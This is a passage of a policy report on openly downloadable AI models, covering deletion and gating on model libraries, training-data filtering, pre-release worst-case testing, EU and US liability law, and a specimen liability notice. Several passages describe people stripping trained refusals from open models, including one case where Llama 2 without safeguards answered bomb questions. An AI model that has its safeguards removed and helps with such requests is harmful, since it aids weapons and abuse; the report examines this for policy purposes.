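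The 63% is the share of surviving models that a library had once deleted. It doesn't prove that deletion fails, because Cui and colleagues started from links that still worked, so their sample could not include models that had disappeared for good. Judging deletion requires the share of deleted models that survive. The only clue to that share here is the 5,000 or so copies that 404 Media found, about a tenth of what Civitai removed. More copies surely existed elsewhere.

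### What ends at download

Once the file is on a user's computer, the author and the library lose three powers that an API provider keeps.

Model libraries can't monitor how a model is used after download. Hugging Face knows which accounts downloaded a gated model and when, but not what the users did with it.

Model libraries cannot revoke a downloaded copy, even if the author later withdraws the user's access on Hugging Face. People who expect a model to be deleted download it early. In 2023, when Civitai began enforcing stricter rules, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on their list of favourites. Civitai later sold a feature called Vault, which kept a model available to a user even after the site had deleted it. Announcing the 2025 ban in advance was fair to people with harmless models, but it also gave archivists time to save copies.

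Model libraries cannot force users to update a model they have downloaded. If a medical model turns out to give dangerous doses for children, its author can publish a corrected version and email everyone who was granted access, but a clinic that misses the email will keep using the old one.

After download, a library keeps some control over programs that fetch a model each time they start instead of keeping a copy. Deleting or updating the model affects these programs immediately, unless their owners have set them to use a fixed version. The people affected are mostly those who were not trying to hide anything. Longpre and colleagues found that automated software accounts for many downloads of older models, which some test systems load without anyone using them.

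### Safeguards inside the weights

A safeguard against misuse lasts after download only if it is in the weights, because the user keeps only the file. Trained refusals are in the weights, but people with modest skill can remove them with further training. Developers have therefore tried to make models that lack dangerous knowledge from the start.

In the most encouraging study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights, then trained the models from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 3,000 books. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training,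 failed more than ten times sooner.

The same study found that a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user pastes it into the prompt. Filtering is therefore no obstacle to someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them, though it is more of an obstacle to someone who does not know what to look for.

Filtering has worked less well for sexual images. The developers of Wan, an open video model, reported filtering inappropriate content from its training data. People have nevertheless fine-tuned it to produce such content, and Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the fake sexual videos they collected to Wan. This is consistent with the biology result because pornography is easy to find, so anyone can supply what the developers left out. Detailed text about growing and spreading pathogens is scarcer, and a person who has collected 3,000 books'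 worth of it has already made substantial progress toward being able to do so.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that removing examples of attack code from a model's training data does not remove its ability to attack computers, because a model that understands software can work out an attack without them. This seems right. A developer could remove that ability only by making the model bad at programming, and few people would want such a model.

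### Testing before release

Developers can also find out how dangerous a model could become before they publish it. Attackers will modify the model, so developers have to test more than the finished version. They also have to remove its refusals, fine-tune it for the dangerous task, give it useful tools and then measure what it can do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it in August 2025. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

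OpenAI's testing is about the best evidence a developer can offer, but the results can become outdated. Someone may later find a better way to train the model, or combine it with tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights.

Libraries could test some models themselves. The 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues checked by hand made up about 0.15% of the models on Hugging Face but received almost half of all downloads. Testing only the most popular models would therefore cover a lot of use with little work. However, this approach would have missed nearly every celebrity model on Civitai, because those models typically had a few hundred downloads each.

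### Is gating futile?

Zhuo and colleagues think access controls "fall apart" when models become widely available. They point out that a gated model can leak, or other people can build an equivalent. The usual example is Meta's first Llama model, which Meta offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. A copy was circulating on 4chan about a week later. On this view, gating a model inconveniences honest users without hindering attackers.

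The argument is strong when applied to the technically skilled, financially motivated attackers that Zhuo and colleagues have in mind. A criminal group that expects to earn thousands of dollars from a model will not mind spending an afternoon looking for a copy. The same is true of anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. One leaked copy is enough for them, so a gate delays them by a few days at most.

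Many people who misuse image models have little technical skill. Cui and colleagues found that those who request fake nudes on 4chan generally can't make the images themselves and rely on a small group of regulars who do it for them. An extra step may well stop such people even if it isn't secure, as long as it takes more effort than someone acting on impulse is willing to make.

The same finding can support the other side. Suppose 1,000 people a month want to make ten fake images each, and a gate causes 900 of them to give up. The number of images falls from 10,000 to 1,000. But if one of the remaining 100 then makes all the images those 900 people wanted, the total returns to 10,000. The regulars on 4chan fill such requests for free, and Cui and colleagues cite commercial websites that charge as little as six cents an image.

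The disagreement is partly about what people do after they give up. Having to ask still deters some people, because they must find the board, post the photograph in public and wait for a stranger to reply. But it won't deter a determined ex-partner, and ordinary people now seem to be the main targets. In the study, 55.8% of the fake images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. Removing celebrity models does little to protect them, because newer tools need only one photograph and no special model of the victim.

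I would read this evidence differently for each use of a gate, and a library does not have to treat all its models the same way.

Switching off a demo or gating an image model takes little effort and probably prevents some casual abuse. Gating a model that could help with a biological weapon offers almost no protection, so a developer who is relying on the gate should not publish the weights.

Better evidence could settle much of the argument about casual misuse. Three measurements would help most:

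| Measurement | Result that would suggest gating and deletion are futile | Result that would suggest friction works |
|---|---|---|
| Pick 1,000 deleted models at random and look for copies after one, six and twelve months | Copies of most models exist and get about as many downloads as the originals did | Most models are gone, or their copies get few downloads |
| Gate a random half of new image models, with their authors' agreement, and count downloads of every copy | Total downloads are about the same for both halves | Total downloads are much lower for the gated half |
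| Trace fake images found online to the models that made them, before and after a ban | The number of images soon recovers, with other models or websites replacing the banned ones | The number stays down |

The first measurement would avoid the problem with the 63% figure because it starts with the deletions. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models would be a good starting point. The second would also show which uses a gate deters, if the library asked people who turned back what they had wanted the model for. The third is the closest to what matters but the least precise. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model made each image, and such guesses are sometimes wrong.

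None of these measurements would work for rare disasters. A library cannot restrict access to half of its dangerous biology models and wait to see which half leads to an attack. Decisions about those models have to be based on tests run before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

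## Who is legally responsible for a downloaded model

Nobody can recall a downloaded model's weights, but a person harmed by the model can still sue for compensation. The defendant could be the author who uploaded it, a company that built a product on it, the library that hosted it or the person who used it. Authors usually try to disclaim liability in the licence, which gives other people permission to use the model.

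### What licences disclaim

Many model authors use the MIT or Apache 2.0 software licence. Both let anyone run, change and sell the model, and both offer it "as is". The author gives no warranty (a promise that the model works or suits a particular purpose) and accepts no liability for damage. Apache 2.0 makes an exception for liability that the law imposes anyway, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets a company sell its customers a warranty on the model, but the company must compensate the original authors if that warranty leads to a claim against them.

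Use-restricted licences keep these disclaimers and add a list of forbidden uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, which the image model Stable Diffusion used in 2022. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids exploiting children, spreading false information to harm someone and giving medical advice, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same bans. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, though nobody can force updates on them.

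Meta's Llama licences refer to a separate usage policy and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Users must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims over how they use or distribute the model, much as API customers indemnify their providers. A small firm that builds on Llama could therefore end up paying Meta's legal costs as well as its own.

The bans are difficult to enforce. The author has to find the offender, and the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights at all, since an automatic process sets the numbers. If copyright does not protect them, the bans depend on contract law, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to a contract.

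A disclaimer in a model's licence applies only between the author and the user, so it does not bind a cyclist hit by a delivery robot that runs the model. Some laws also override what the parties agreed. German law, for example, does not let people exclude liability in advance for harm they cause on purpose, and American courts generally do not let the seller of a defective new product disclaim liability for injuries. Disclaimers work much better against users who only lose money. If a free model garbles a firm's accounts, the firm has little chance of recovering the cost from the model's author.

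### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

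Proving a defect in a neural network is hard for an outsider, so the Directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the case is still too technical to prove in the normal way, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

Software now counts as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It is less clear whether weights on their own count. The Directive does not treat information as a product, and gives e-books and "mere source code" as examples. A weights file does nothing until a program runs it, so its author could argue that it is closer to source code than to an app. That argument would not help a company that has built the weights into an app, because the app is plainly software.

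The Directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) ("AI agents") gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive would not change that. A person shown in a fake nude image could not claim under the Directive for the invasion of privacy. They might have a claim for a diagnosed psychological illness, but they would have to show that the image model was defective, and it may have worked as its maker intended.

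Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or cap this liability to an injured person. An "as is" clause is therefore no defence, even if that person clicked to accept it.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original wording, "after 9 December", but a correction made the date one day earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products that reached the market before then remain under the 1985 rules. It is not obvious how this applies to a model first uploaded in 2025 and downloaded in 2027. EU product law usually treats each item separately, which suits physical goods better than copies of a file.

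### Free and open-source models

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. A student who shares a model as a hobby is therefore outside the new rules.

Being free is not enough to qualify a product for the exemption, because a free product can still be part of a business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"), doubts that the exemption would cover a free tool on a company's website, but is not certain. The same doubt applies to an AI company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid API.

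Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. On Hugging Face, a gated model's author receives each user's email address. The author should keep the exemption if they use the addresses only to warn about security faults, but probably loses it if they add them to a marketing list.

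Use-restricted licences such as OpenRAIL may not qualify as open source under the Directive, which describes licences that let anyone run, copy and change the software freely. This should make little difference to hobbyists who choose OpenRAIL, because the Directive only covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whatever their licence.

If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model. If the model came from another business, a person injured by a defect can claim the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. A small software firm that supplies a model can ask the company to waive that right in their contract.

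### When fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

A company that sells a model under its own name is a manufacturer, however little it changed. So is anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
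2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Fine-tuning a chatbot to write in a friendlier style would probably meet neither condition. Turning it into a tool that calculates drug doses, or removing its refusals, could easily meet both. The first condition depends on what the original developer wrote down. If the developer's risk assessment already discusses people removing the refusals, the developer has foreseen that change, and the modifier could argue that it was not substantial.

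It is also unclear when a modification is outside the original developer's control. The European Parliament and Council defined control to include modifications that the manufacturer authorises. An open licence expressly allows everyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that a commercial developer authorised every fine-tuned version and is liable for its defects. That reading would make publishing weights very risky for a business. Courts may well reject it because developers cannot supervise changes made by strangers, but the definition does not rule it out.

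Liability for updates also differs between hosted and downloaded models. A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains responsible for defects they introduce and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. If a user does not install a safety update the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer may escape liability for harm the update would have prevented.

### The state of national laws

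EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and the other five, including Spain, had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law on 8 October, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* ("New product liability law"), notes that the law keeps the exemption for non-commercial open-source software. In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

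Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, advises software makers to act as if the new rules already applied. That is sensible for a business, but the delay could still leave an injured person worse off. A directive binds governments and does not directly create duties for private companies, so an Austrian consumer would have to sue under the old law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the Directive where the law's wording allows. If the suit failed, the consumer might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

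National laws will also differ slightly. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could be valuable to AI developers, whose models often fail in ways that nobody predicted. Germany keeps it for most products, while Finland does not allow it.

### Roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, mostly with fines, but it does not compensate victims. A breach can still help a victim in court, because under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

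The Act defines "provider" more narrowly than the rest of this report does. It means someone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that downloads a chatbot to answer its staff's questions is normally just a deployer.

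A company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications or judges credit, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A recruitment agency that adapts a downloaded chatbot to rank applicants therefore takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, even though someone else trained the model.

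General-purpose models have a separate test. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treated a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Few fine-tuners will come close. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens:

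- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold for a modifier: one third of that = 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The fine-tuning would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the threshold. A modifier that reaches it only has to document its own changes and the data it used, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, since removing a model's refusals takes very little computing.

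The Act also exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to meet its transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Providers of open general-purpose models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or downstream developers, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The documentation exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

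The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or cap user numbers, so Llama's 700-million-user rule disqualifies it. Here, unlike under the Directive, an author's choice of licence can create extra work.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as toys. Until then, a rejected applicant or an injured child's parents cannot rely on a breach of those duties.

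### The library as host

A model library in the EU has the same basic protection as a social network. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material that users upload if the host does not know about the material and removes it quickly after finding out. The Act does not oblige hosts to search everything they store. A detailed complaint can count as knowledge, so a library that ignores one may lose its protection.

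The new Directive adds little to this for ordinary model pages. An online platform can be liable as a distributor only if consumers can buy from traders through it and an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or someone under its control. Even then, it escapes liability if it names a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request. Hugging Face shows the uploader's name on each page, which makes such confusion unlikely. Its position is weaker when it sells access to a model running on its own computers, because it then supplies a service as well as storing a file.

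Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, European Commission, December 2026). The Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned systems, so an open-source licence is no defence.

The ban's reach into libraries is less clear. It applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model is only one part of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. A web page that turns visitors' uploaded photographs into nude images is clearly a system, but a LoRA file made for the same purpose may not be, because it does nothing until someone loads it into other software. A library would be wise to remove both, since the file has no other purpose and a regulator might reject the distinction.

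In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An uploaded model seems to fit that description, although most existing court decisions concern posts and videos. The protection is less certain when a library runs the model, because the library's own computers then help produce the harmful output. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, but it does not cover the models that made them.

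### Claims in the United States

Most American injury claims depend on state law. To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused the harm. Product liability does not always require proof of carelessness, but it generally applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. It is therefore unlikely to cover a hobbyist who shares one free model.

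American courts have long disagreed about whether something intangible can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. It contrasted books with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments.

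In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to an AI character in a chatbot app and killed himself. The judge let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its messages. The judge also let her pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component. The same theory could apply to a developer whose downloaded weights end up in somebody else's app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

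Other families have brought similar claims. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in California. Those cases concern chatbots hosted by companies that controlled the model throughout. No widely reported judgment has held the developer of freely downloadable weights liable for what a later user did with them.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that a later modification caused it. These two defences probably matter most for downloaded models.

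In early 2024 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly* that neither developers nor the companies deploying their models should carry all the liability. It expected both the courts and Congress to take up the question. The Garcia ruling is consistent with sharing liability, since it kept two companies in the case, but it gives little guidance on how to divide it.

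### Example: a mushroom app

A hobbyist trains a model to identify mushrooms from photographs and uploads it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Some of the training photographs show death caps labelled as an edible species. A company fine-tunes the model to cover more species, removes its "not sure" answer because customers dislike it, and sells the result as an app. A customer photographs a death cap, and the app identifies it as the edible species. The customer eats the mushroom and needs a liver transplant.

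| Possible defendant | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Liable without fault if the app was defective | Negligence, product liability or misleading advertising |
| The hobbyist | Outside the Directive; a negligence claim under national law is possible | Negligence is possible but hard to prove; product liability is unlikely |
| The library | Protected as a host if it did not know of anything illegal | Probably protected by Section 230 |
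| The app store | Liable only if it seemed to be the supplier and cannot name a responsible EU business | Unsettled; courts have disagreed about online marketplaces |

The company is the obvious defendant in both places. In the EU, the customer could claim medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it. The company could not blame the hobbyist's photographs, because it is responsible for every component it built into the app. A warning to consult an expert would not be enough to make a defective app safe, although a court might reduce the award if the customer carelessly ignored the warning.

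The company's best argument would be that it supplied information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, ruling that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An American company would likewise cite the mushroom encyclopedia. Both arguments seem weaker for an app, because the customer relied on it to perform a task, more like a pilot using a chart, and the fault lay partly in a design decision to remove "not sure".

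To succeed against the hobbyist, the customer would need evidence of carelessness, such as messages showing that the hobbyist knew about the wrong labels and said nothing. The Apache disclaimer would not block this claim, since the customer never accepted the licence, but it would probably block the company from recovering its own losses from the hobbyist. In practice, few lawyers would pursue someone with no insurance and little money.

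If the company is a two-person start-up that has closed, a customer in the EU might get nothing unless the country has a compensation scheme. But if a large business had supplied the original model commercially, the customer could sue that business for the mislabelled photographs. In Europe, the customer could sue it as the maker of a defective component, and in the United States, on the theory used against Google.

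### Whether developers should be liable

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objects to making developers liable for general-purpose models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard compares such models to web browsers and word processors, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He argues that if the makers were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure.

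The point about size is convincing, because spending $500,000 to defend a lawsuit would hardly affect Meta but would put most small laboratories out of business, even if they won. The comparison with a word processor is less convincing. The maker of a word processor can do almost nothing to make it useless to a fraudster without ruining it for everyone else. But a model developer can remove text about biological weapons from the training data, test what the model can do without its refusals, or keep the weights private.

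Harris (2023), a former Meta employee, argues for the opposite rule in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*. He wants no exemption for open models and would make all AI developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, would also bear some of the liability. One of his students installed a version of Llama 2 without its safety features on a laptop in 15 minutes, and it answered questions about making bombs. Harris argues that a developer that can foresee such misuse should not be able to leave the public with the consequences.

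That goes well beyond the new Directive, under which manufacturers are expected to plan for inattentive users and children, but little in it suggests that they are liable for every crime committed with their products. Harris's rule would also be difficult to apply. A victim of a fake image usually cannot tell which model made it, let alone prove that the fraudster or abuser would have failed without that model. The threat of a lawsuit would affect careful companies most, because anonymous uploaders would ignore it. Harris accepts that harmless models need less regulation, but one of his suggested markers of higher risk, a size above 10 billion weights, would now apply to many ordinary models.

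European politicians are having a similar argument. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the law to cover testing and development as well. The product rules apply only once a product reaches the market or enters service, but an AI agent can break into someone's computer while its developer is still testing it.

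Howard and Harris disagree most about harm that the developer could have prevented. Howard's approach works well for the mushroom app, since the company chose the use, tested the product and took the customers' money. It works badly for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because there may be no company between the developer and the user to regulate. The case for developer liability is therefore strongest when the danger is severe and reasonable testing would have revealed it before release. A negligence rule limited to such cases would let a small laboratory defend itself by showing that it had done the tests.

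The EU's exemption depends on whether someone supplied the model commercially. That is a fair guide to who can afford insurance, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is. A well-funded charity could release a model with serious biological abilities and fall outside the Directive, while a two-person firm selling a recipe app would be liable even if it was not at fault.

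## What a liability notice for a downloadable model should say

A small software firm that fine-tunes a model can become its legal manufacturer without realising it, because model licences rarely mention product law. A liability notice would explain which harms the publisher is liable for and which duties the user takes on. Neither the AI Act nor the new product liability rules require a single document that explains both, though model cards, library metadata and AI Act documentation each cover part of this.

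### The fields, and the reason for each

The notice should begin with the publisher's legal name, so that an injured person knows whom to sue, and a contact for reporting safety problems. Hobbyists may prefer a pseudonym, but they can still say that they are private individuals and give a working email address.

**The exact version and file hash** let users confirm that the notice applies to their file. This matters because many people download repackaged copies. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Such groups often compress the weights, which produces a new file with a new hash and possibly new faults.

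The publisher should attach the full text of **the licence, with any terms inherited from the base model**. A label such as "MIT" is a poor substitute because the permission and its conditions are in the text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences lacked the licence text. Labels on fine-tuned models can also be wrong. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), licences tend to drift from restrictive, such as Llama's, to permissive as people build new models on old ones. Users who trust the new label may break original terms that still apply.

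**Intended and forbidden uses** should be specific enough for a reader to tell whether a particular use is allowed. Courts consider reasonably foreseeable use when they judge a product's safety, so "not for medical use" is unconvincing for a model trained on hospital letters.

For **known hazards and tests**, the publisher should give the number of cases, the results and what nobody has tested. It should address deliberate misuse separately. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks in model cards with incidents reported in the news. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, while malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents.

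The notice needs a field for **safeguards that only the hosted version has**, because a developer may try the model on the publisher's website and assume that the download behaves the same way.

The publisher should also explain which liability it disclaims and which it cannot disclaim. An injured person who reads only "as is, no liability" may give up a valid claim.

The notice should give examples, specific to the model, of acts that make the user legally responsible, such as substantially modifying it, because few readers will know what counts as "substantial". Users should also record their changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, advises companies to track small modifications in case they add up to a new general-purpose model under the AI Act. A record can also help protect a company that modified a product, because under the text of the Product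 Liability Directive published by the Council of the EU (2024), the company escapes liability if it proves that the damage came from a part its modification did not affect.

The notice should state **the user's duties to monitor, update and report**, because the publisher relies on users to learn about faults. It should separate duties that the law or licence imposes from the publisher's requests. It should also describe tasks specifically, for example "compare 50 outputs a month with the originals" rather than "monitor performance".

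Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so users need to know in advance how the publisher will announce a withdrawal. The announcement should appear somewhere that will stay available after the model's page is deleted, and the publisher should explain in it whether the reason is safety or something else, such as a copyright dispute.

Finally, the notice should state **its date and the jurisdictions it covers**, so readers can judge whether the legal parts still apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on substantial modification and on who is responsible along the supply chain, so a notice that is accurate in Germany today could be wrong there in a year. The same notice may already be wrong under Texas law.

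### What existing documents cover

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short, standard descriptions of models. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints their list of suggested contents. On Hugging Face, the card is the main text of a model's page, and its header contains metadata, such as the licence, that other software can read.

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers a good understanding of their models' capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum information they must provide.

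| Field | Model card, as first proposed | Hugging Face metadata | AI Act minimum for downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and contact | Yes | Account name | No |
| Version and hash | Version | Hash for the current state of the model's page | Release date |
| Licence | Yes | Label | Yes |
| Terms inherited from the base model | No | Name of the base model | No |
| Intended and forbidden uses | Yes | Type of task | Yes |
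| Hazards and tests | Yes | Test results, if the author enters them | Limitations, but no list of hazards |
| Safeguards missing from the download | No | No | No |
| Limits of the publisher's liability | No | No | No |
| Acts that make the user responsible | No | No | No |
| Duties to monitor, update and report | No | No | No |
| How the publisher will announce a withdrawal | No | No | No |
| Date and jurisdictions | Date | Date | Date |

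The AI Act's list mostly covers what a developer needs to get the model working, such as input formats and software versions. The Act's open-source exemption frees many downloadable models even from those requirements.

Authors also leave many fields blank. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, limitations or similar matters, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the author had left the template text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards, or 2% of all those collected, described an actual risk.

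Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, looked at what software could extract from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each:

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

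The software did not find an intended use for any of the models. That is probably a fault in the software, because *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some safety evaluation in about 65 of 100 cards, though it was often superficial. The results differ partly because the studies sampled different models, and popular models tend to have better cards.

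Lack of time only partly explains why models lack documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and weekly downloads of the models rose moderately afterwards. A liability notice would take longer, mainly because the publisher has to test the model before reporting results.

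### A specimen notice

The notice below is an illustration and not legal advice. The company, the models and the test results are invented. Lindenhof Text, a German firm, fine-tuned a base model called Heron 8B to rewrite hospital discharge letters in plain English. It gives the weights away and sells a hosted version. The short layer is for everyone who downloads the model:

> **LetterClear 8B, version 1.2**
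>
> This model rewrites hospital letters for patients. **It sometimes changes the dose of a medicine.** This happened in 14 of 2,000 test letters. A clinician must compare every letter with the original before a patient sees it.
>
> Our hosted service checks doses automatically. This download does not.
>
> You may become legally responsible for harm if you sell the model under your own name or change what it does. Nothing here removes an injured patient's rights against us.
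>
> Report a problem: safety@lindenhof.example

The full layer is for the person who decides whether to use the model, and for that person's lawyer:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Lindenhof Text GmbH, Leipzig, Germany. We answer safety reports within two working days. |
| Version | LetterClear 8B, version 1.2. The hash of the weights file begins 7c1e90ab, and the machine-readable copy gives it in full. If your file has a different hash, our test results may not apply to it. |
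| Licence | Heron Community Licence, attached in full. It comes from our base model and forbids using the model to give medical advice. You must pass this ban on with every copy or modified version. |
| Uses | Intended: rewriting English discharge letters for adults, with a clinician checking each one. Forbidden: diagnosis, choosing treatments or doses, and answering patients' questions. |
| Hazards and tests | Two clinicians compared 2,000 rewritten letters with the originals. In 14 the dose had changed, and 31 left out a warning. We have not tested letters about children, other languages or compressed versions. Someone could use the model to forge a hospital letter. |
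| Missing safeguards | Our hosted service blocks letters whose numbers or units differ from the original. It caught 13 of the 14 changed doses. The download has no such check. |
| Our liability | As far as the law allows, we accept no liability for your business losses. We cannot exclude liability to people who are injured because our product is defective, or for harm we cause on purpose. |
| When you become responsible | You may count as the manufacturer or legal provider if you sell the model under your own name, train it to do something new or riskier, or use it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Keep a record of your changes. |
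| What we ask of you | Compare 50 letters a month with the originals, even if a clinician has already approved them. Install safety updates within 14 days. Report changed doses to us without patients' names. |
| Withdrawal | We will email registered users and add the file's hash to our public withdrawal list. Your copy will keep working, so you will have to delete it yourself. |
| Date and places | 14 December 2026. Covers Germany only. We will review this notice by 14 June 2027. |

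### Notices that nobody reads

Most people do not read terms before they accept them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those shoppers read only a small part of it.

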